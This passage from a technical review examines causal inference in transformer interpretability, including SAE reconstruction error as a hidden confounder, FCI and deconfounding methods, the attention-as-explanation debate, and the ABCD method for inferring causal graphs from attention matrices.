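In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) include such a confounder in their causal graph. They study medical models that answer questions about images, and look for the attention heads through which a misleading sentence overrides a correct reading of a scan. Their graph has an unobserved variable for influences such as overlapping wording and visual ambiguity, with arrows to both the hidden states and the answer. Ranking heads by activity would mix each head's own effect with these shared influences, so they rank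 heads by intervention instead. They assume this confounding exists but don't measure its size. They also treat the variable as separate from the image and the text, but in a deterministic model wording and ambiguity can only act through the input, so a researcher could in principle measure such properties of the prompt or vary them independently.

### Reconstruction error as a latent variable

An SAE's features leave out part of the activation, but the next layer takes the whole activation as input. If two later features both depend on the missing part, it is a latent confounder.

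Papers report the size of the error in different ways. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) measures fidelity as one minus the ratio of the error vector's length to the activation's length. It treats fidelity as a bound on what an analysis of features can establish, because no manipulation of the features can reach the error. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses the fraction of variance unexplained, which is based on squared lengths. If the activations average zero, an error with a fifth of the activation's length gives a fidelity of 80 per cent but leaves only about 4 per cent of the variance unexplained. The second figure is more relevant to confounding, since correlations depend on variances.

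A third measure, loss recovered, compares how much next-token prediction worsens when the reconstruction replaces the activation with how much it worsens when the activation is ablated. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports values from 98.2 to 99.7 per cent for SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. These SAEs had between about 980 and 1,990 features active per token, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used SAEs with about 100. High values also don't rule out confounding, because a signal the SAE misses can connect two features without having much effect on the next token.

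The table shows how much confounding a missed signal can cause. It uses H₁ and H₂ again but splits u into a part that the features capture, which the analyst controls for, and an independent part that they miss. The last column gives the number of prompts needed for an 80 per cent chance of finding the false edge at the 5 per cent level.

| Share of u's variance missed | Correlation of H₁ and H₂ that remains | Prompts needed |
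|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 29 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 280 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 3,500 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 80,000 |

A test on the 8,551 sentences that Yin and colleagues used would usually produce the false edge if the features missed 5 per cent of the shared signal. An analyst can't tell from the overall error which row applies, because an SAE that misses 5 per cent of the total variance may capture one signal completely and miss another entirely.

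Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAE error is far more regular than independent random noise at each layer, which could not connect features in different layers. They collected about 247,000 activations per setting from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and used linear regression to predict each SAE's error from the original activation. Depending on the SAE, this explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error vector and 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in its squared length. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens.

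Making the SAE wider removes only part of the error. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined, the part that linear regression couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as the number of features grew by orders of magnitude, with the number active at once held fixed. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into that layer explained only 6 to 10 per cent of the error. Restoring either the predictable or the unpredictable part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so later layers do use the missing information. These experiments show that the error is systematic, but none of them measured how much correlation it creates between features.

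Features can also contaminate one another. An SAE has many more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. In the theoretical model of Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, projecting the stream onto a feature's direction therefore also picks up part of the others:

$$\hat{Z} = D^{\top} D Z$$

Here Z holds the true feature values, the columns of D are the features' unit-length directions, and Ẑ holds the values read by projecting onto those directions. Suppose features 1 and 2 are independent, each with variance 1, and their directions are at right angles. Both directions have an inner product of 0.3 with the direction of a third feature, which is independent of the first two and has variance 9. The readings of features 1 and 2 then have a correlation of 0.45. Controlling for the reading of feature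 3 changes the correlation to −0.21, because that reading also depends on features 1 and 2, which makes it a collider. A trained encoder is more flexible than a simple projection and may avoid some of these false correlations.

To reduce the overlap, the same paper penalises it while fine-tuning an SAE with 65,536 features. It then fine-tunes Gemma 2 2B with the SAE in place after layer 13. Accuracy on school mathematics problems did not differ significantly between penalty strengths. The later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction, so all information has to pass through the features and there is no hidden error at that point. However, a graph of the features would describe the fine-tuned model, which may work differently from the original.

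### Recording or conditioning on the whole stream

The most direct remedy is to record everything. For SAE features, this means keeping the error as a separate variable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* writes the residual stream as x = decode(a) + e, where a is the vector of feature values and e is the error. Together, a and e reproduce the stream exactly, so recording both at every position leaves out no common cause that passes through the stream. But it also brings back the faithfulness violations that determinism causes.

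A more selective approach is to record only H₁ and H₂ and control for the residual stream at some earlier point. Any common cause of the two must affect H₁ through the stream that enters layer 5, so controlling for that state at every token position would remove all the confounding. But that state also determines H₁. Once it is held constant, H₁ can't vary, and its effect on H₂ can't be detected. Controlling for a later state, such as the stream after layer 6, would also hide the effect, because any effect of H₁ on H₂ has to pass through that state.

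In practice, an analyst would have to control for only a summary of the earlier state, such as its main directions of variation or a few of its features. The aim is to remove u while leaving e₁, which supplies the independent variation in H₁. How well this works depends on how much of u the summary misses, as in the table above. A summary that also captures most of e₁ leaves little variation to test, so the test needs more prompts.

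Social scientists face a similar choice when the content of a text may confound a study. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) proposes to control for SAE features of the text. It uses a Lasso regression and conditional independence tests to select a small set of features that correlate with the treatment, then adjusts for them with a standard method for estimating effects. The approach assumes that the selected features contain all the relevant confounders and that there is overlap, meaning the treatment can still vary among texts with the same selected features. An analyst could apply this to activations by treating H₁ as the treatment and selecting features from before layer 5. However, a set of features rich enough to contain every confounder could also determine H₁, which would violate overlap.

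### FCI when confounding is dense

The FCI algorithm doesn't assume causal sufficiency, but its output is most informative when a hidden variable affects only a few of the measured ones. Suppose the hidden variable u affects only H₁ and H₂, and a researcher generates prompts in which one random choice X affects H₁ and another random choice W affects H₂. In the data, X is independent of H₂. If H₁ affected H₂, X would normally affect H₂ too, so FCI rules out H₁ as a cause of H₂. W is likewise independent of H₁, so FCI rules out H₂ as a cause of H₁. H₁ and H₂ are still dependent, which leaves only a latent confounder, so FCI draws a two-headed edge between them.

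This still requires faithfulness. If H₁ did affect H₂ but an opposing effect cancelled that influence, X and H₂ would still be independent, and FCI would wrongly report pure confounding.

Now let u reach 100 recorded components, none of which affects any other. Controlling for s of them leaves a correlation of 1/(s + 2) between any two of the rest. This is never zero, so with enough data FCI keeps all 4,950 possible edges. It finds no independences that would orient them, so it puts a circle at both ends of each. *Robust causal structure learning with some hidden variables* (Frot, Nandy and Maathuis, 2017) describes the general problem that when a few hidden variables affect many observed ones, most observed variables remain dependent whatever the analyst controls for. The resulting graph is dense and takes a lot of computation to learn, and the algorithm can orient very few of its edges.

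Knowing the layer order gives limited help. Bang and Didelez (2025), in *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables*, study a version of FCI for variables that fall into known tiers, such as childhood and adulthood in a health study. Later tiers can't affect earlier ones, just as later layers can't. They prove that the algorithm can restrict its search for separating sets to variables no later than one of the pair under test, which reduces the number of tests without changing the result. The order also turns the circle at the later end of each edge between tiers into an arrowhead. The circle at the earlier end remains unless another rule resolves it. For the 100 components, the arrowheads added by the layer order would only show that later components don't affect earlier ones, which the analyst already knew. Where the earlier circle remained, it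 would still be unclear whether the earlier component affects the later one, they share a source, or both. Bang and Didelez also assume the faithfulness condition, and it is still unknown whether their full algorithm finds everything that the tests and the order imply.

The usual guarantees and benchmarks don't cover this situation either. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (2011) calls FCI computationally infeasible for large graphs and introduces a faster variant, but its proofs that both algorithms converge on the right answer cover only sparse settings. In a set of simulations from *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2026), variables had only about two neighbours each on average, even counting the edges added by hidden variables. *Causal Discovery in Mixtures of Populations* (2023) says FCI can detect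 confounders that act on only two observed variables, and treats "pervasive" confounding as a separate problem with its own methods.

### Removing shared variation

Those methods rely on a signal with many readers being easy to find. Among the 100 components, the direction in which all of them rise and fall together has variance 101, while every direction orthogonal to it has variance 1. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, would pick it out. Subtracting it reduces the correlation between any two components from 0.5 to −0.01. With only two components, the same step would leave a correlation of −1, so the method depends on u having many readers.

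Frot and colleagues work with the inverse of the covariance matrix instead. They split it into two parts:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = K - L$$

K is sparse and describes the direct relations among the measured variables. L has low rank and contains the influence of the hidden ones. For the 100 components, K is the identity matrix, which correctly implies no edges, and every entry of L is 1/101. An ordinary method such as PC can then use K as if there were no confounding. *The DeCAMFounder* (Agrawal, Squires and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to nonlinear effects, using principal components to estimate the hidden variation. Its scoring method provably recovers a correct order of the variables, but in a transformer the order is already known.

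These methods need a few hidden signals with wide influence and only a few direct causes for each measured variable. It isn't clear that a transformer meets either requirement. The residual stream carries many signals, some of which only a few components read. A recorded component may also have real effects on many others, which would look much like the effects of a hidden confounder. Subtracting the shared variation could delete those real edges along with the false ones.

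### The case for strong edges

Even if sufficiency fails, the largest edges might still be right. The best argument for this comes from a regression that includes many readers of the same source. Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2018), in *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models*, show that, when hidden variables H affect both the predictors X and the outcome, regression recovers the true weights β plus a bias b:

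$$b = \mathrm{Cov}(X)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, H)\,\delta$$

where δ is the direct effect of the hidden variables on the outcome. If k earlier components read u and none of them affects H₂, then β is zero and each false edge has weight 1/(k + 1). That is 0.5 for a single component, but 0.09 for ten and 0.01 for a hundred. Confounding that touches many predictors therefore produces many weak edges, and a strong edge probably has some other explanation.

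The Lasso penalty alone doesn't remove these weak edges. It shrinks each to (1 − τ)/(k + 1), which stays above zero until τ reaches 1, but the small real edge from W disappears at τ = 0.4. A cut-off on the fitted weights works better. In an unpenalised regression with enough data, any cut-off between 0.01 and 0.2 would separate W from a hundred false parents. Ćevid and colleagues transform the data before running the Lasso. Their Trim transform caps the singular values of the data matrix, which measure how much the data varies in each direction, at their median. This weakens widely shared signals without the analyst having to decide how many there are.

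Models whose circuits are known provide some supporting evidence. On the 16 main synthetic cases in InterpBench, a collection of small transformers built to contain specified circuits, CircuitLasso added an average of only 0.44 false edges per case, and 81 per cent of its errors were missed edges. Yin and colleagues report more false edges, 0.54 and 0.85 per case, for two methods based on interventions. But the correct circuits had only two to eight edges, and the variables were outputs of attention and MLP modules, so there was no SAE error. The result is therefore weak evidence about a graph of SAE features in a model trained on ordinary text.

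The dilution argument also fails when few recorded features read from a source. SAE features are meant to respond to narrow concepts, so a signal such as "-self" may reach only one or two features in each layer. If those features contain little else, the false edge can be very strong. In the original example, reducing the variance of e₁ and e₂ from 1 to 0.01 raises both the correlation and the regression weight to 0.99. Features that persist across layers may be near-copies of a shared source.

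The strength of an edge limits what could have produced it. If a single source explains the whole dependence between H₁ and H₂, and the relations are linear, their correlation is the product of their correlations with that source. A correlation of 0.9 therefore requires a source correlated at least 0.9 with each. More generally, if unrecorded sources explain at most 20 per cent of the variance in each component, they can't create a correlation above 0.2. Epidemiologists usually have to guess these limits because they can't observe the confounder. In a transformer, anyone with the weights can compute the SAE error, the omitted heads and the states at other positions, and measure how much of the variance in H₁ and H₂ each predicts. An edge much stronger than those sources could produce together is unlikely to be due to them.

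## Deciding whether attention weights show what caused an output

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether a high attention weight on a token means that the token influenced the output. Each weight records how much one head reads from one token position while it computes another, so a table of weights looks like a list of causes and seems to offer a simpler way to find connections. The patterns are often easy to interpret, too. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe early studies that found heads linking verbs to their objects and pronouns to the people they refer to. Some systems still present attention as an explanation. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, built a classifier that predicts which laws apply to a legal case and gives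 the highest-weighted sentences as the reason.

### What a weight determines

At a given position, a head's output is o = Σ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ is the weight on position j and vⱼ is the vector the head copies from there. Suppose a researcher removes token k and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. If the vectors stay the same, the output changes by

$$o' - o = a_k\left(\bar{v}_{-k} - v_k\right)$$

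where the term with the bar is the weighted average of the other tokens' vectors. The effect depends on the weight and on how much the token's vector differs from the rest. A token with a weight of 0.9 has no effect if its vector equals that average.

The table uses the weights from the earlier softmax example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Each token's vector is a single number here.

| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Change in output if removed |
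|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 | +0.75 |
| Second | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.05 | +0.09 |
| Third | 0.09 | 4 | 0.36 | −0.35 |

The third token has the smallest weight but contributes most of the output. Removing the first token, which contributes little, has the largest effect because the third token's weight then rises from 0.09 to 0.27. The three tokens rank in a different order by weight, by contribution and by removal effect.

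*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the same rescaling to estimate the effect of removing one step from a model's written reasoning. The paper describes the estimate as approximate because removing a step also changes the keys and values of later steps.

The softmax also makes each token's weight depend on every other token's score. If the third token's score rises from 0 to 2, the first token's weight falls from 0.67 to 0.42, even though its own score hasn't changed.

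After the first layer, a position can hold information from other words, so a weight on that position is no longer a weight on just the word there. If an early head has copied "Mary" to the position of "and", a later head can read the name from there, and its weights would then be high on "and".

The prompt affects both the attention weights and the vectors they multiply, and both affect what the head writes, so in a causal graph the weight is a variable between the prompt and the output. In an ordinary linear causal model, each edge has a fixed strength. An attention weight acts as an edge strength only for one prompt, one head and one vector, and it can change with the next prompt. An attention weight can also stay the same when the output changes. For example, if a head always gives the name in the prompt a weight of 0.9, the weight is the same for "Mary" and "John", but the head copies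 whichever name is there.

### Tests on recurrent classifiers

The best-known criticism is *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Its main models were BiLSTMs, a type of recurrent network, which is an older design that reads text one word at a time and carries a hidden state from each word to the next. A BiLSTM reads in both directions, so the hidden state at each word can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer averaged these states, and a classifier made its prediction from the average.

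They first compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance: the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed, and the change in the prediction after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives averages for three of their datasets, with a range where the averages differed between classes. The last column is for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

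| Dataset | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and deletion, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Sports newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Anaemia records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on the order of about 69 per cent of word pairs, where chance would give 50 per cent. Gradients and deletion agreed with each other more closely than either did with attention on nearly every dataset. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that neither gradients nor deletion is a true measure of importance, and that many irrelevant words could add noise to τ. But noise alone would not explain why agreement was much higher when the model processed words separately. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM reduced agreement, because it mixes information between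 words before the attention layer assigns its weights.

Next, they changed the weights and left the hidden states alone. For one negative film review, randomly shuffling the weights typically moved the predicted probability by only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. In the same review, the model's own attention highlighted "waste", while an alternative highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction. They found very different alternatives for many examples in every dataset. The main exception was the records of patients whom the model classified as diabetic, in which a few words were decisive and changing the attention changed the prediction.

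In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked only whether the weights show which inputs to the attention layer matter, regardless of which words those inputs came from. In models that sort texts into five or ten classes, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest and reran the classifier. Zeroing the largest weight usually changed the output more than zeroing a random one. In their main recurrent models, however, neither change altered the predicted class for 84 to 90 per cent of texts.

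They then removed items one at a time until the predicted class changed. If attention weights rank importance well, removing the highest-weighted items first should change the prediction quickly. This order usually took fewer removals than a random one, but ranking items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight often took fewer still. In every model that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking beat the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it lost.

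The formula for the head's output suggests that this is because the gradient with respect to a weight, if the vectors are fixed, measures how strongly the corresponding vector pushes the decision, which the weight itself does not show. Multiplying the gradient by the weight gives the item's contribution, shown in the fourth column of the earlier table. Serrano and Smith also tested this product, which often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient alone.

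Mixing again made a large difference. Predictions changed after fewer removals when the model mixed information only between close neighbours, and after fewer still when it did no mixing. With no mixing, attention ranked items about as well as gradients or better. The legal classifier of Pawar and colleagues resembles the models with no mixing because it encodes each sentence of a case separately. So its weights belong to individual sentences, although a heavily weighted sentence could still count against the law in question.

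### The case for the defence

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any model would produce them. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the first one false. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, which the classifier reduces to a single score, so many sets of weights will inevitably give the same result.

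"Attention is not not Explanation" also tested whether models performed worse with equal attention weights on every word. Scores on the two news tasks barely changed. On one, the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960. Changing the weights would have little effect on such a task whether or not they explain the model's outputs, so the paper excluded both news datasets. On the diabetes task, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

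To make the comparison fairer, they trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while attending differently. The training loss for each text was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how far the new model's prediction is from the original's, and the second measures how far apart their attention weights are. A larger λ rewards greater differences in attention. On IMDb, one model trained this way scored 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, but its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.615, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who treats attention as the only true explanation of a model's decision.

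The final test used each set of attention weights in a simple classifier that sees each word without its context. The classifier's scores show how useful each set was.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
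| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped on all four tasks, so they are not arbitrary. The alternative weights did much worse on three of them. But this doesn't prove that the alternative weights misdescribe the model that produced them. Training changed that model's encoder as well as its attention, so the encoder may have moved information to the positions where the alternative weights are high. The simple classifier could not use information moved in this way, because it processes each word separately.

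### The debate in causal terms

Much of the disagreement comes from intervening on different variables. Jain and Wallace change the attention weights while holding the vectors fixed. Finding a second set of weights that gives the same output shows that the way attention was divided didn't matter in that case, not that the tokens didn't matter. Suppose two tokens both have the value 1. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same output as 0.1 and 0.9, but setting both values to 0 changes the output. If shuffling the weights rarely changes the output, that is better evidence that they have little effect than a single alternative set found by searching, which may be an exception.

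The models that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained are different causal systems with similar outputs, so their attention weights can disagree even if each set accurately describes its own model. Serrano and Smith come closest to testing a causal edge, because they cut the connection between one position and the output and leave the encoder unchanged. Their results support using attention as a rough guide to which connections matter, but not as a measure of how strong each connection is.

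*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) concluded that researchers who want to find the most important input words should use methods designed for that, such as gradients and deletion. However, those methods don't show the route by which a word affected the output, and attention could still help with that.

### Predicting the effects of removal in language models

The main 2019 experiments either used one attention layer on top of a recurrent encoder or tested only the last of two attention layers. Serrano and Smith cautioned that other kinds of attention might behave differently. A large transformer has hundreds of attention heads, and its attention layers themselves mix information between positions.

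Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tested whether attention can predict which parts of a prompt influenced an answer. Their method, AT2, gives each source, such as a sentence in a document, the score

$$\mathrm{score}(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, A_{lh}(s)$$

A is the attention that head h in layer l pays to the source while the model writes the answer. The coefficient θ sets how much that head counts and is the same for every prompt. The researchers learned the coefficients by experiment. For each of 2,000 training examples, they hid 32 random selections of sources, one selection at a time, and recorded how likely the model was to give its original answer. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the scores of the remaining sources tracked these probabilities. This took about 64,000 forward passes, but scoring a new answer doesn't require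 hiding any more sources.

AT2 was tested on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a small DeepSeek reasoning model whose written thoughts also served as sources. It predicted the effects of removing sources about as well as a separate model fitted to each answer with dozens or more ablations. It also beat a gradient method and a plain average of the attention weights. The average performed especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. The choice of heads matters. For example, when Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a player's shortest field goal, one head in layer 19 attended to the three distances in the text, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words.

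*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied what happens when a prompt tells a model not to use a certain word. Average attention to the forbidden word was nearly the same when the model used it anyway (0.011) as when it obeyed (0.012). The averages cover all heads, so they could hide a difference in one or two heads.

AT2's success means that attention contains information about causes, but the method needed interventions to extract it. Its coefficients also don't identify which heads caused the answer, because heads can be confounded just as features can. A head that didn't cause the answer can still be a good predictor because it attends to the same words as one that did.

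The test is also somewhat biased towards attention, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed a source by stopping every head from attending to it. A source that no head attended to therefore could not have had an effect. But AT2 counts only direct attention from the answer to the source. A source can also affect the answer through the words between them, and removing it this way blocks that route too. AT2 can account for these indirect effects only if they correlate with direct attention.

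### Redirecting attention

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) directly changed the attention of four language models. They added a constant to the pre-softmax attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head. The largest constant, 2, raised average attention to these tokens by 16 to 24 per cent at a distance of five tokens.

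They then measured how well the models used earlier context. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by 2.8 percentage points at a distance of 15 tokens but got 1.5 points worse at 40, and the overall effect was about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got up to 5 points worse, although that result comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model is doing rather than controlling it.

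It is unclear how strong the intervention was. Adding 2 to a score multiplies that token's weight by 7.4 relative to the tokens left alone. In a single head, a rise of only 16 to 24 per cent would mean that the favoured tokens already held about 80 per cent of the weight. Dangal and Shakya also did not check whether attention changed at distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where some of the most important null results occurred.

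In another experiment, Dangal and Shakya inserted commas at likely clause boundaries. In GPT-2, this lowered the probability of a target word 80 tokens later by 0.007. Inserting random content words lowered it by 0.029, but those words also went into random positions. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the commas improved the target's rank. Dangal and Shakya infer that such tokens contribute through the information in their hidden states and not through the attention they receive. But that information can reach later tokens only through attention. The existing attention to a comma may already carry enough of it, in which case extra attention wouldn't help but removing the existing attention could do harm.

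The paper's retrieval test asked whether a model ranked the correct name above three others that had appeared in the text. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84 per cent of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5 per cent. Attention falls more steeply with distance in the LLaMA model, so its lower score is what one would expect if attention mattered, although the paper presents the result as the opposite. The results within each model are better evidence for the paper's view. OPT's success rate rose from 36 to 84 per cent as the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, while its average attention fell. However, the facts were also spaced further apart at greater distances.

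### Comparing weights with effects at single positions

In some models, attention weights and causal effects agree closely. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained small models, with one head per layer, to match brackets. The second-layer head gave the most recent unclosed bracket a weight of about 0.98 or more. Evenly spread attention would have given it 0.013. Blocking that connection made accuracy collapse on long-distance matches. At that weight, nearly everything the head writes comes from one position, so blocking that position replaces almost all of the head's output, and the layer has no other head that could supply the same information.

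When a model has more sources to read from, the attention weights can stop matching the effects of removing each source. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) studied a model that uses attention to choose among the outputs of earlier layers instead of among tokens. In the input to the MLPs, the current block of layers received an average weight of 0.60, and removing it lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.25. The original token vectors received less than half that weight, but removing them lowered the log-probability by 6.38.

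*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) found a similar mismatch between tokens in a two-layer transformer trained on a number theory problem. The model receives 128 numbers that describe an elliptic curve and predicts, with about 99 per cent accuracy, whether the curve's rank (a measure of how many rational points it has) is 0 or 1. Konda took pairs of curves with different ranks and copied the residual stream at one position from one curve to the other. Konda measured the effect as the average share of the difference between the two outputs that the copying restored.

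| Position | Attention weight | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | under 0.01 | 0.034 |
| 13 | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| 19 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| 7 | 0.069 | 0.018 |
| 11 | 0.101 | under 0.01 |

Position 31 had the largest effect but received less than 1 per cent of the attention. Position 11 received the most attention but wasn't among the ten most influential positions. Attention was a more reliable guide to the general pattern. Across 50 trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads attended more to prime-numbered positions than to the others, and seven of the ten most influential positions in the model Konda examined were prime.

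However, the two columns measure different connections. The attention weights come from one of the four heads in the first layer, while patching a position changes what every head reads there, and another head may attend strongly to position 31. Patching also changes the position's key, which can alter the weights, so an average weight recorded on unpatched inputs may not apply during the experiment. A closer comparison would patch only the vector that this head reads from each position and keep that head's attention weights fixed.

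## Inferring a causal graph from the attention matrix

One token can influence another directly or through a third, and an attention weight doesn't distinguish the two. Causal discovery is designed to separate them, so some researchers have run it on the attention matrix. *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023) proposes ABCD (attention-based causal discovery), which infers a graph from one run of a pretrained model on one input. The graph's nodes are the tokens of that input, such as the words of a review or the films someone has watched, rather than the model's heads or features.

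### How ABCD works

ABCD relies on a resemblance between two equations. In a linear structural model, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own noise term. If G holds the direct effects, U the noise terms and the diagonal matrix Λ their sizes, then

$$X = GX + \Lambda U, \qquad \text{so} \qquad X = (I - G)^{-1}\Lambda U$$

Each entry of (I − G)⁻¹ adds up the effects of one variable on another along every directed path. For example, a direct effect of 0.5 followed by another of 0.5 contributes 0.25. An attention head computes

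$$Z = AV$$

where row i of A holds the weights that token i gives to each token, the rows of V are the value vectors, and the rows of Z are the head's outputs. ABCD matches Z with the variables X, V with the noise U, and A with (I − G)⁻¹Λ. An attention weight then represents a total effect, and the direct effects have to be worked out from it in four steps.

1. Run the model on the sequence and take the attention matrix A from the last layer. Each head has its own matrix and therefore its own graph.
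2. Compute AAᵀ, treat it as the covariance matrix of the tokens, and convert it to correlations.
3. Use partial correlations to test whether two tokens are independent given others.
4. Pass these tests to an algorithm that allows latent confounders. Rohekar and colleagues use one called iterative causal discovery, whose output has the same arrowheads and circles as FCI's.

The second step assumes that C_V, the covariance matrix of the tokens' value vectors, is the identity matrix. Otherwise the covariance matrix of the outputs, A C_V Aᵀ, doesn't equal AAᵀ. There is only one prompt, so the variation comes from the columns of V. Each column gives one number per token, and ABCD treats it as one draw of the noise.

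### A three-token example

Suppose a head has these attention weights:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AA^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.375 \end{pmatrix}$$

The covariance of tokens 1 and 3 after controlling for token 2 is 0.25 − (0.5 × 0.25)/0.5 = 0. ABCD therefore removes the edge between them, even though token 3's attention weight on token 1 is 0.25. The other two edges remain, leaving the chain 1–2–3.

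The edge disappears because token 3 divides its attention between tokens 1 and 2 in the same proportion as token 2 does. Token 3's output is half of token 2's output plus half of token 3's own value vector, so token 2's output already contains everything token 1 contributes.

Perfectly even attention has the same effect. If each token in a GPT-style model gives equal weight to itself and every earlier token, the output at each position is a running average, which depends on earlier tokens only through the previous average. ABCD would then connect each token only to its immediate neighbours, whatever the text, even though the head doesn't favour any token.

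### The theorem and its assumptions

Rohekar and colleagues prove that the true graph behind a sequence belongs to the equivalence class that ABCD finds, if the discovery algorithm makes no errors of its own. They assume the following.

- A structural causal model generated each training sequence. Different sequences can have different graphs.
- Training gives each token an output vector in the last attention layer that identifies the token. Rohekar and colleagues say that BERT's training satisfies this. (BERT is a 2018 Google model that reads text in both directions and learns by filling in masked words.)
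- The outputs of that layer follow a linear model with independent Gaussian noise.
- The value vectors of different tokens are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
- The Markov and faithfulness conditions hold.

ABCD does not assume causal sufficiency, since its output graph can include latent confounders. Rohekar and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer's prediction errors can distort the correlations, and that one wrong test can cause further mistakes in the graph. They expect ABCD to become more accurate as transformers do.

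The weak step in the proof is the claim that the output vectors must have the same causal graph as the tokens because each vector identifies its token. Suppose every token attends only to itself. Each output can still identify its token, but AAᵀ is the identity matrix, so the graph has no edges, whatever process generated the text. Training on masked words makes this case unlikely, because the model must use the other words to predict the masked ones. But the attention weights that best predict masked words need not equal the total effects in a causal model of the text.

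### What happens when the assumptions change

The table repeats the example with one change at a time.

| Case | Tokens 1 and 2 | Tokens 2 and 3 | Tokens 1 and 3 | Tokens 1 and 3, controlling for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Value vectors of 1 and 3 correlated at 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Residual connection included | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
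| Token 3's weights changed to 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.01 | −0.56 |

In the second row, the attention weights are the same as before, but the edge between tokens 1 and 3 reappears. If the test treats 64 columns of V as 64 samples, a partial correlation of 0.38 is significant at the 1 per cent level. ABCD would still remove the edge, because it computes its correlations from A alone.

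Rohekar and colleagues justify uncorrelated value vectors by treating the columns of W_V as independent and appealing to the central limit theorem. But that theorem concerns the shape of a distribution. It says that a sum of many independent terms is approximately Gaussian, and it doesn't make the values of two tokens uncorrelated. Even if the entries of W_V are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ²,

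$$\mathrm{Cov}(v_i, v_j) = \sigma^2\, y_i \cdot y_j$$

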